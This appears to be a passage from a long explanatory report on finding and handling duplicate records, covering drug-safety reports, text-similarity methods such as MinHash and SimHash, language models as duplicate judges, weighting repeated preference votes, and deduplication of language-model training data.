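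The new version did no better than the old one in the European country, where reporting was closer to the global pattern. It also still has some trouble with mass treatment. *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, a guide from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains VigiBase, still advises caution with reports from large public campaigns such as tuberculosis programmes. Thousands of people of similar age may take the same drug in the same week, and their reports will look alike even though each is about a different patient.

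### Comparing texts by their shared phrases

News stories, complaints and prompts have few coded fields, so programs usually compare their wording. One common method breaks each text into *shingles*, meaning every run of a fixed number of consecutive words or characters. With two-word runs, "the robotaxi blocked an ambulance" has four shingles: "the robotaxi", "robotaxi blocked", "blocked an" and "an ambulance".

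The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two combined. If the second text is "a robotaxi blocked an ambulance", the two share three shingles out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. Changing one word has a large effect here because the texts are so short, but it would hardly matter in a full news article.

Calculating this for every pair is slow. Leskovec (2025) estimates in the Stanford course *Mining Massive Datasets* that a computer making a million comparisons a second would take five days to check a million documents and more than a year to check ten million. Two techniques make the search manageable.

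The first, *MinHash*, replaces each text with a short list of numbers. To produce each number, it in effect puts every shingle in the collection into a random order and records which of the text's shingles comes first. Two texts have the same first shingle exactly when both contain the earliest shingle in their combined set. Every shingle in that set is equally likely to be the earliest, so the chance that their first shingles match equals their Jaccard similarity.

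Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the texts, with a standard error of 0.04 when the true similarity is 0.8. Instead of shuffling, real programs use hash functions, which assign each shingle an effectively random number.

The second technique, *locality-sensitive hashing*, avoids comparing every pair of signatures. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, and two texts become a candidate pair if at least one band is identical in both. If their similarity is s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r. The chance that a band differs is 1 − s^r, and the chance that all b bands differ is (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of becoming a candidate pair is therefore:

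1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec uses 20 bands of five numbers. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes how its developers cleaned text for training language models in many languages, uses 14 bands of eight. Applying the formula to both gives:

| Similarity of the pair | Chance of comparison, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of comparison, 14 bands of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% |
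| 0.6 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |
| 0.9 | Almost 100% | 99.96% |

Longer bands make accidental matches rarer but miss more true ones. The 14-band version never compares about 8% of the pairs whose similarity is exactly at the threshold of 0.8. The 20-band version misses almost none of them, but it checks many more pairs that turn out to be too different. If the program then calculates the actual similarity of those extra pairs, they add only computing time.

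Developers also use these techniques on the data that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search for repeated training samples that uses runs of seven characters and a similarity threshold of 0.95, then checks each candidate pair exactly. The check guarantees that accepted pairs meet the threshold, but it can't recover similar pairs that the banding step missed.

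Exact and approximate matching can give very different results. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching flagged 5.8% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts as duplicates, while MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 flagged 31.3%. Some of the additional matches may be wrong, because some users paste a long template and change only the part that matters, and a program that compares shared phrases may treat these prompts as the same request.

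*SimHash* instead reduces each text to a single fingerprint, often of 64 bits. As lecture notes from Princeton University explain, SimHash gives every word its own random list of +1s and −1s. It multiplies each list by the number of times the word occurs, adds the lists, and keeps only the sign of each total as one bit of the fingerprint. Changing a few words in a long text flips few of the signs, so near-duplicates have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, found that for a collection of eight billion web pages, it worked well to use 64-bit fingerprints and treat pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits.

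This version of SimHash ignores word order, so "the car hit the robot" and "the robot hit the car" get the same fingerprint. Shingles preserve some word order, but both methods miss paraphrases. For example, "Self-driving taxi delays emergency crew" shares no words with "the robotaxi blocked an ambulance".

### Embeddings, and why a good threshold stops working

An embedding can catch paraphrases because it places texts with similar meanings close together, even if they use different words. Programs usually measure closeness by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated.

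Janiczak and colleagues used embeddings to compare the written accounts in their FDA reports. The median similarity was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of non-duplicates. A cutoff of 0.72 separated them well. But when the researchers compared only reports from the same safety review, which concern the same drugs and side effects, the separation was much worse:

| Pairs compared | Cutoff | Duplicates caught (sensitivity) | Non-duplicates correctly left alone (specificity) | Median similarity of non-duplicates |
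| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across all topics | 0.72 | 96% | 94% | 0.48 |
| Within one review | 0.76 | 92% | 70% | 0.67 |

The duplicates were as similar as before, with a median similarity of 0.87, but the non-duplicates had become more alike, because reports about different patients with liver failure after taking the same drug contain much of the same information. The original cutoff of 0.72 would have done even worse within a review, because a lower cutoff flags every pair that the higher one does, plus others.

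Specificity can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a review contains 100 reports, including ten pairs of duplicates. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 4,940 are not duplicates. With 92% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the program would flag about nine true pairs and nearly 1,500 false ones. Even at 94% specificity, it would flag about 300 false pairs. Embeddings can shorten the list of pairs to check, but on this evidence they aren't enough on their own to identify which reports describe the same patient.

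Thresholds vary just as much between kinds of data. Arena counted prompts as repeats at a cosine similarity of 0.7, but that number would mean something different with another embedding model or with medical reports. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a Jaccard threshold of 0.2 matched product listings from two shops with 99.4% precision and 91.0% recall. That threshold would probably produce huge numbers of false matches in the news archives described earlier, since two articles about different robotaxi accidents can easily share a fifth of their vocabulary.

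The same threshold can also perform very differently across countries. In *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014) asked national drug-safety centres to check duplicates flagged by an early version of vigiMatch. The centres judged 86% of the flagged reports in the UK to be confirmed or likely duplicates, compared with 64% in Denmark and 33% in Spain. The Spanish results were still useful, because 89% of the duplicates confirmed there were new to the national centre, which had its own detection process.

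The threshold in vigiMatch was originally calculated by assuming that the scores of duplicates and non-duplicates each followed a bell curve, but the result was unstable and tended to rise over time. It was replaced with the average score of known duplicates, which was simple and stable. However, if the scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of all such duplicates fall below it. This may partly explain why the older version's recall ranged from only 24% to 53%.

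The best remedy is to label a sample of pairs from the same kind of data and set the threshold on those. A program can also use different thresholds for different pairs. Pavani and colleagues required a higher score when two records had few completed fields in common, since there were fewer fields in which they could differ. In the music catalogue, this raised the purity of the clusters (the extent to which each contains records of only one thing) from 78% to 86%.

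### How one false match can merge two groups

After scoring the pairs, a program has to group the items into clusters. The simplest rule is to join all items linked by a chain of matches. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. This is called *chaining*, and it is a risk because near-duplication, unlike identity, isn't transitive.

Pavani and colleagues give an example with three restaurant records. Two are for restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, with different addresses and phone numbers. The third contains only the name. Because it contradicts neither of the others, the program matches it to both, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88, and so merges the Portland and Seattle records without ever comparing them directly. A drug-safety report with no age, date or dose could connect two patients in the same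 way.

They measured the effect with the *F1 score*, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On a benchmark of five million records, F1 was 0.667 when each record joined only its best match. Following every chain reduced it to 0.002, because common values linked huge numbers of unrelated records. On a collection of academic references, however, following chains raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885. The pairwise matches there were much more accurate, and many references to the same paper were connected only through other references.

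Chaining is therefore most dangerous when the pairwise matches are unreliable. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* also follows chains, with a threshold of 0.8, and keeps one document from each cluster. Chaining is less risky here than with incomplete forms, because a long document can't closely match two others unless those two also overlap. But a chain of gradual revisions can still connect very different texts.

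The strictest safeguard is *complete linkage*, which requires every report in a cluster to match every other. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses it for vigiMatch. Zhang and colleagues used a similar rule for their AI incident dataset, *RiskNet*.

Complete linkage tends to split large clusters instead. A patient with six reports, like the one who took niraparib, has 15 pairs of reports. If the program recognises each pair with a probability of 80% and the errors are independent, all 15 would match only 3.5% of the time, so complete linkage would almost always split the reports into two or more clusters. Chaining would join all six more than 99% of the time. The patients with the most duplicates are therefore the most likely to remain overcounted under complete linkage, though by less than before deduplication.

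Pavani and colleagues tried a compromise called *verified merge*. The program first builds small clusters by assigning each record to its best match. Before joining two clusters, it compares up to three typical records from each, and a single clear mismatch prevents the merger. In the restaurant example, this forces the program to compare Portland with Seattle. On the five-million-record benchmark, F1 stayed at 0.667. In the music catalogue, where the pairwise matches were less reliable, verification let through so many false mergers that joining clusters reduced F1 from 0.540 to 0.277.

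### Language models as judges of duplicates

A language model can read two records and decide whether they describe the same thing, with little or no special training. The largest recent test comes from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists and company registers from 45 jurisdictions. Its analysts have labelled 755,540 pairs of records, and Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, used samples of these to compare language models with the organisation's rule-based program:

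| Judge | Precision | True matches missed | Distinct pairs wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based program | 84.5% | 0.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 8.0% | 3% |

The rule-based program is lenient by design, because human analysts review its suggestions. It also relies heavily on names. It gave a score of 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name but have different national ID numbers and fathers. The language models handled such conflicts better. Their errors were mostly missed matches, either because a name was written in different alphabets or because they treated a small typing error, such as a date off by one day, as proof that two records described different people.

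These figures look better than they would for most pools because 77% of the pairs in the test were true matches. A third of the pairs, all matches, followed automatically from an earlier merger and had never needed a separate judgment. In most pools, duplicates are a small minority even among the candidates. If only one candidate pair in 100 were a duplicate, GPT-4o's error rates would give about 99 correct matches and nearly 390 false ones for every 10,000 pairs, a precision of about 20%. Precision might be higher in practice, because the distinct pairs in this test were unusually hard to tell apart.

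A language model isn't always better than a simple rule. On the 2,194 pairs of product listings in *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*, a language model had 99.9% precision and 90.2% recall, almost the same as the Jaccard rule. Giving it examples and guidance about product codes reduced its recall to 84.6%. Without these additions, though, the model and the rule made different mistakes. Only the rule was right on 67 pairs, only the model was right on 64, and both were wrong on 41. Having a person review the pairs on which they disagree could therefore catch most of each one's errors.

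Cost also limits where language models can be used. Pavani and colleagues paid about $450 per million pairs for a language model's judgments. At that price, judging every pair in VigiBase would cost more than $400 billion. Instead, the researchers had the model label a training set, then trained a much smaller program on those labels, which cost $12 per million pairs.

Language models show a more surprising weakness when they judge whether a new record belongs to an existing cluster. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested this with records of French companies that had won public contracts. They showed each model between one and 16 confirmed records of a company, then asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. Some new records did, while others came from a different company with a similar name.

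Models were more likely to accept a match when they were given more records. With 16 records instead of one, the rate of false matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, by 24 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22 points in Claude Haiku 5.5. One of the open models, Qwen2.5-32B, accepted 5% of the wrong companies with one record and 37% with 16. The share of right companies it accepted also rose, from 18% to 88%, but its underlying ability to tell right companies from wrong ones improved only slightly.

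This probably happens because each different record adds details, such as a town or part of a name, that an unrelated company might share. Prompt length was not the cause, because repeating one record 16 times lowered the false-match rate in five of the six open models. The effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify a company.

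One false match also made another more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from the wrong company, then showed the open models another record from that company. The models accepted it 16 to 32 percentage points more often than when all four records were correct. Clusters can therefore grow through false matches even when the program doesn't join records through chains of matched pairs.

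Nobody seems to have tested this on news reports of AI incidents, but the risk is clear. A famous accident covered in dozens of articles has many more details for a new story to match than an obscure one. A model given all those articles might group reports of similar accidents with the famous one. The famous accident would then look even more widely covered, and the other accidents would disappear from the count.

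Stricter matching can limit the problem. Han and colleagues simulated records arriving one at a time and used labelled examples to set a single acceptance threshold for each model, instead of accepting any record with a predicted match probability above 50%. At the precision they required, this raised recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 for five of the six open models, with no detectable loss of precision and no extra model calls. Setting a separate threshold for each cluster size brought no further improvement.

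## Removing, capping or weighting duplicates, and when repetition is information

Once a program has sorted reports into clusters, somebody has to decide how much each cluster should count. Suppose a company uses 20 votes to estimate what share of its users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. Ten votes came from ten different people, four of whom chose A. The other ten came from one frequent user, who chose A eight times. The tally is 12 to 8 for A, although six of the ten other voters chose B.

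The company could keep one of the frequent user's votes and delete the rest, or cap the cluster at three votes. It could also keep all ten and weight each by 1/m, where m is the size of the cluster, so that together they count as one vote. Or it could weight each vote by 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between votes in the cluster. With ten votes and ρ = 0.5, each vote counts as about 0.18 and the cluster as about 1.8.

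The correlation-based weight follows from a standard rule for combining independent averages, which weights each one by the inverse of its variance. If a single vote has variance v, the average of a cluster of m votes has variance v(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. The inverse is proportional to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is the cluster's effective sample size. Dividing by m gives each vote a weight of 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

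| Remedy | Votes the cluster counts as | Share for A | Effective sample size if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 60% | 20 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Keep one at random | 1 | 36% or 45% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Keep three at random | 3 | 38%, 46% or 54% | 13 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Weight 1/m | 1 | 44% | 12 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Correlation-based weight, set for ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 46% | 13.5 | 11.8 | 10.5 |

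The last three columns apply to any pool of ten single reports and one cluster of ten. If ρ is 0.5, every remedy gives a much more precise estimate than the raw tally, and the remedies differ little from one another. An analyst who has only a rough idea of ρ therefore loses little precision by guessing it or by using 1/m. But if the cluster's members are close to independent, any of these corrections wastes good data.

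The choice of remedy matters more for what the result measures. A weight of 1/m gives each person one vote, which is right if the company wants to know what share of its *users* prefer A. The correlation-based weight gives the frequent user 1.8 votes. This reduces chance error, but it also moves the result toward frequent users' tastes if those differ from everyone else's.

Keeping one report from each group assumes that the others add nothing, which is true of exact duplicates but not of ten separate votes. It also does the most harm when reports are wrongly grouped. An older matching program would have removed thousands of VigiBase reports, although most were probably from separate patients. If each report in a group of m is instead weighted by 1/m, a wrongly grouped report loses weight but stays in the data. OpenAI applied this idea to rankings by averaging the loss within each prompt,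 and clone-robust weights extend it to answers that have no clear cluster boundaries.

A cap limits the influence of any one source and doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but it doesn't correct for duplicates in clusters at or below the limit. For example, a cap of three would leave thirty cases with three copies each unchanged.

The correlation-based weight is in effect a gradual cap at 1/ρ. Lee turns the formula around to find how many reports from one cluster would equal n₀ independent ones:

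Reports needed = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, a cluster of nine reports is worth 1.8 independent ones, a cluster of 19 is worth 1.9, and a cluster of any size is worth less than 2.

### The right correlation depends on the question

The value of ρ that suits an average can be wrong for other questions about the same reports. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example with pairs of scores between 0 and 1. In half the pairs, chosen at random, the two scores are identical. In the other half, they add up to 1, as 0.95 and 0.05 do. The two effects cancel, so the correlation between the scores is zero.

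Now suppose an analyst wants to count the scores above 0.9. Both scores exceed 0.9 in a tenth of the identical pairs and none of the mirrored ones, which makes 5% of all pairs. If the scores were independent, this would happen in only 1% of pairs. The correlation for this question is therefore 0.44, and the variance of the count is 44% higher than for independent scores. If the scores were severity ratings, an analyst who estimated ρ from average severity would be overconfident about the number of severe cases.

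Agreement on the right answer can also look like dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measures the correlation between repeated judgments by one language model separately for items that are truly correct and items that are truly incorrect. If the two groups were pooled, an accurate model would seem to have highly correlated errors, because its ten judgments of a correct item would all be "correct". In the pooled data, two reasoning models appeared to have much higher correlations than the others, but the difference disappeared when the calculation accounted for the true answers. Estimating ρ therefore usually requires a sample of reports with known answers.

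### Corrections that leave the data whole

An analyst can keep every report at full weight and correct only the stated uncertainty. If ρ is roughly known, the simplest method is to multiply the usual standard error by the square root of the design effect. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider.

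*Cluster-robust standard errors* need no estimate of ρ. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each report, adds up the differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. The analyst then adds up these squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of reports to get the standard error of the average. Errors shared within a cluster add up before the squaring, so they raise the standard error more than errors that cancel.

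For the 20 votes, this gives a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 11 from the usual formula, but if ρ is 0.5, the correct figure is about 20. The method does badly here because there are only 11 clusters and one of them holds half the votes. It works best with dozens of clusters, none of which dominates. Like the design effect, it leaves the estimate at 60%.

Clusters also matter when developers test a model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used personal details about them, and the other did not. The researchers trained a reward model on some participants' choices and tested it on the others', rotating the groups until everyone had been in the test group. The criteria for scoring answers also came only from the training participants. The model predicted 72.8%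 of the choices correctly. If the researchers had split the data by judgment instead of by person, the model could have learned a person's tastes from some choices and used them to predict the rest. The result would then have been a weaker measure of how well the model predicts new users' choices. For the same reason, all news stories about one AI incident belong on the same side of the split.

A database can also keep one report of each case and store the number of reports in a separate column. Analysts can then count cases and still see how much attention each one received. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of European Portuguese web text. Its software can instead keep all the duplicates and label each one with the identity and size of its cluster, so users can decide later how to handle them.

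### Recording the source at entry

All these corrections depend on knowing which reports belong together, which is much easier to record when a report arrives than to reconstruct later. Since 2020, Norway has required anyone who reports a suspected side effect to be identifiable by a social security number or other personal identifier. According to *Do healthcare professionals and patients provide the same kind of information*, a summary the researchers published on the drug-safety website RxISK, the requirement made it easy to find cases in which a patient and a health professional had reported the same reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine.

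A national identifier can't link copies that cross borders. Janiczak and colleagues note that drug-safety reports have no unique global numbers, and expect that regulators will have to keep looking for duplicates until they do. They also mention a more modest measure: draft international guidance asks companies to cite journal articles in a standard format, which would make it easier to link several companies' reports of one published case.

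TransCelerate, a drug-industry group, proposes a larger change, in which companies and regulators would look up the latest version of each case on demand instead of sending one another copies. The group describes one report that became more than 200 through repeated forwarding. Its members would save a great deal of work. The proposal is still a concept, which the group plans to demonstrate with a simulation.

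For preference datasets, the provenance record should instead name the rater, the prompt, the model that wrote each answer and the dataset the answer came from. When a language model supplies the labels, the record should also name the data used to train that model. This would show, for example, that ArmoRM's labels partly reflect GPT-4's ratings.

### What a second report can add

The Norwegian researchers compared 127 pairs of reports in which a patient and a health professional described the same reaction. Professionals more often gave details of the vaccine dose, clinical observations, test results and their views on the cause. Patients more often mentioned dietary supplements, effects on their quality of life and their own explanations. In 85% of the pairs, at least half of the information in the written accounts was complementary. Neither group gave significantly more of the information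 needed to judge whether the vaccine was responsible.

Keeping only the professional's report would therefore often discard useful evidence, such as a supplement that might have caused the reaction. But the study measured only what the reports contained. It did not test whether experts reached better conclusions with both, and all the reports concerned one type of vaccine during a pandemic. As RxISK suggests, a patient and a professional could fill in one form together, which would preserve both accounts without creating a duplicate.

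Software developers have a similar reason to read duplicate bug reports. The first person to report a crash may write only that the program closed, while a later one includes the error log or the steps that trigger the crash. Linking the reports lets a developer use all the details but count the bug only once.

Repeated judgments also show how consistent a rater is. In the memory study, ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers excluded the repeats from training and tested their model only on the stronger preferences.

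This result gives a rough estimate of noise. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and each judgment matches it with probability p, independently of the other judgment. The two judgments then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% implies that p is 80%, so about one label in five contradicts the person's own preference. For the strong preferences, p is about 85%, so even a perfect model of people's fixed preferences would match only about 85% of the labels. That is a fairer benchmark than 100% for the reward model's accuracy of 72.8%.

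The estimate is uncertain because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people and are therefore correlated. Participants may have remembered some choices, which would make them look more consistent than they are, or changed their minds, which would make them look less consistent. Still, merging each pair of judgments as duplicates would have removed the only direct evidence of noise in the dataset.

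Frequency is also information when the question is how common something is. As with the form letters, a company that wants to know which problem affects the most customers has to count every customer's complaint. Language models learn to predict text, so how often people write something is also part of what the models should learn. But some text on the web, such as menus and legal notices, is copied for reasons unrelated to how often people write it.

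### Repeated text in language-model training

Early research mostly favoured removal. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) cites this result as its reason for deduplicating Portuguese text. Also in 2022, Hernandez and colleagues showed that repeating even a small part of the training text could harm a model, and that the harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats.

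By 2024, the creators of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, argued for removing duplicates within each crawl of the web but not across crawls. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2* that removing more than the largest clusters of duplicates may increase the share of pages that are unique because they are junk.

Later experiments have measured the harm from repetition more precisely. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 344 million parameters on text that was always 10% repeated documents, varying only how many times each of those documents appeared. The largest model did worst when each one appeared about 155 times, performing no better than a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the compute. If the repeats had merely been useless, they would have wasted closer to a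 tenth of the compute.

Showing a large set of documents a few times did less damage, and so did showing a tiny set thousands of times. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with copied data, where fitting the copies competes with learning the general pattern. They are more confident that the peak exists than in the exact loss of a third, which depends on a curve fitted to six models.

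Repeating *everything* equally is much less harmful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that text in a second pass over the same data was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. A token is a word or part of a word, and the value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after roughly this number of passes:

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Concentrating the same total amount of repetition on fewer documents made the models worse. These models were also small, with at most two billion parameters.

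Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, made one of the most direct comparisons of removal and reweighting. They selected 138 billion tokens from a filtered web collection of 3.8 trillion in several ways, and trained a model with seven billion parameters on each selection:

| Method of selection | Average score on 22 tasks | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
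| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep or drop whole groups of duplicates, preserving the original repetition | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random without removing duplicates | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep only documents with at least seven duplicates, one copy each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Rank documents by a quality score and number of duplicates, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

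Preserving the original repetition gave by far the worst average. Removing duplicates before sampling was worse than sampling at random without removing them, even though both methods produced text with few or no repeats. A random sample of less than 4% rarely includes the same document twice, but a document with 20 copies has 20 chances of being included. Random sampling therefore favoured widely copied documents, which tended to be better in this collection. The number of copies was useful information even though repeating the text was harmful, which is a strong argument for storing the count separately.

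The difference depends on how the duplicates are removed. When Fang and colleagues used another team's deduplicated version of the same collection, the average rose from 41.7 to 43.6, only 0.8 points below random sampling, although the gap on MMLU remained large. Some repetition also helped when good text was scarce. With only 280 billion tokens to choose from, including many duplicates, the best method allowed up to five copies of the highest-quality documents.

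A large number of copies isn't always a sign of quality. Penedo and colleagues kept one document from each cluster of copies, recorded the cluster's size, and checked how often their quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters rejected documents with no copies or very many copies more often than those in between. They then repeated documents up to ten times, giving the most repeats to the cluster sizes with the lowest rejection rates. This generally improved models across the nine test languages, including languages where deduplication alone had done little.

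Developers have since adopted several versions of this approach. *Fine PT-PT Web* gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight for very large clusters, which are often spam or standard page text. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a common pattern in which weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so a document with 1,000 copies might count three times as much as one with ten.

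*Olmo 3* (2025) treats removing duplicates and repeating documents as separate steps. Its developers first cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, acknowledging that this discarded the information in the number of copies. They then planned to repeat the documents that a quality classifier rated highest. *Beam Model Technical Report* takes the same approach and uses a curve to set the number of repeats for each of 20 quality levels. This approach depends heavily on the classifier, because the model will see a document several times if the classifier mistakenly rates it highly.

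Removal and partial retention can also compete within documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for passages that recur in otherwise different pages. Their rule starts from a budget for a passage that occurs C times:

Copies to keep ≈ C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With N set to 33.3, a 32-character phrase that occurs ten times keeps eight copies, one that occurs 33 times keeps 12, and one that occurs 200 times keeps only one. Unlike an ordinary cap, this budget of copies eventually falls as a phrase becomes more common, because the most common phrases are usually menus, advertisements and legal notices. Longer passages get a smaller budget, but always at least one copy, and any passage of 512 characters or more keeps exactly one.

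Models trained on this text averaged 52.9 on eight tests, compared with 52.1 when one copy of each repeated passage was kept and 51.9 without further deduplication. Removing whole duplicate documents but not repeated passages lowered the average to 51.5. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the 0.8-point advantage over keeping one copy is only weak evidence for their rule.

What counts as a duplicate may also change as models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how training on a document would change a model's parameters, and compared that change with the one from a translation of the same document. In weaker models the changes depended mainly on surface features such as the language or capital letters. In more capable models, a document and its translation produced increasingly similar changes. If K is the number of equally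 common meanings in a collection and ρ is this similarity, the effective sample size of n documents is:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With K = 1, this is the formula for a single cluster. A collection with a million meanings would be worth at most ten million independent documents to a model with ρ = 0.1, or two million to a model with ρ = 0.5. The same text can therefore contain less independent information for a stronger model, and weights that suit one model may not suit its successor. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to test this with real translations, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. They found that a limited supply of different documents hurt larger models more.

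### Which report to keep

Even with the right clusters and weights, someone who wants one record per case has to decide what it should contain. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently collected version of a web page. For drug-safety reports, Janiczak and colleagues ask whether analysts should keep the first report, the most complete one, or a new report that combines them all. They know of no published research that compares these options.

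The choice could change the results because the reports in a set often disagree. Of the 222 sets that described a serious outcome, 94 disagreed on its type. For example, one report might list only a hospital stay, while another also describes the reaction as life-threatening. Blank fields are easier to handle. When the researchers filled in missing ages and sexes from the written accounts, 34 more sets agreed on age and 28 more on sex, but the number that agreed on all seven items rose only from 36 to 39.

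Suppose three patients each have two reports, the first listing liver failure and the second listing hepatitis. Keeping only the first report gives three cases of liver failure and none of hepatitis, and keeping only the latest gives the reverse. Combining the two gives three of each. If an alarm requires at least three reports of a side effect, the method used determines which side effects can trigger one.

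When FDA reviewers investigate a possible signal, they combine the details of duplicate reports by hand, because one report sometimes contains critical information that the others lack. Doing this automatically for millions of reports would be riskier, since a single false match could create a record of a patient who never existed. Regulators that already hold sets of confirmed duplicates could recalculate their signals under each rule for handling duplicates to find out how many signals depend on the rule used.
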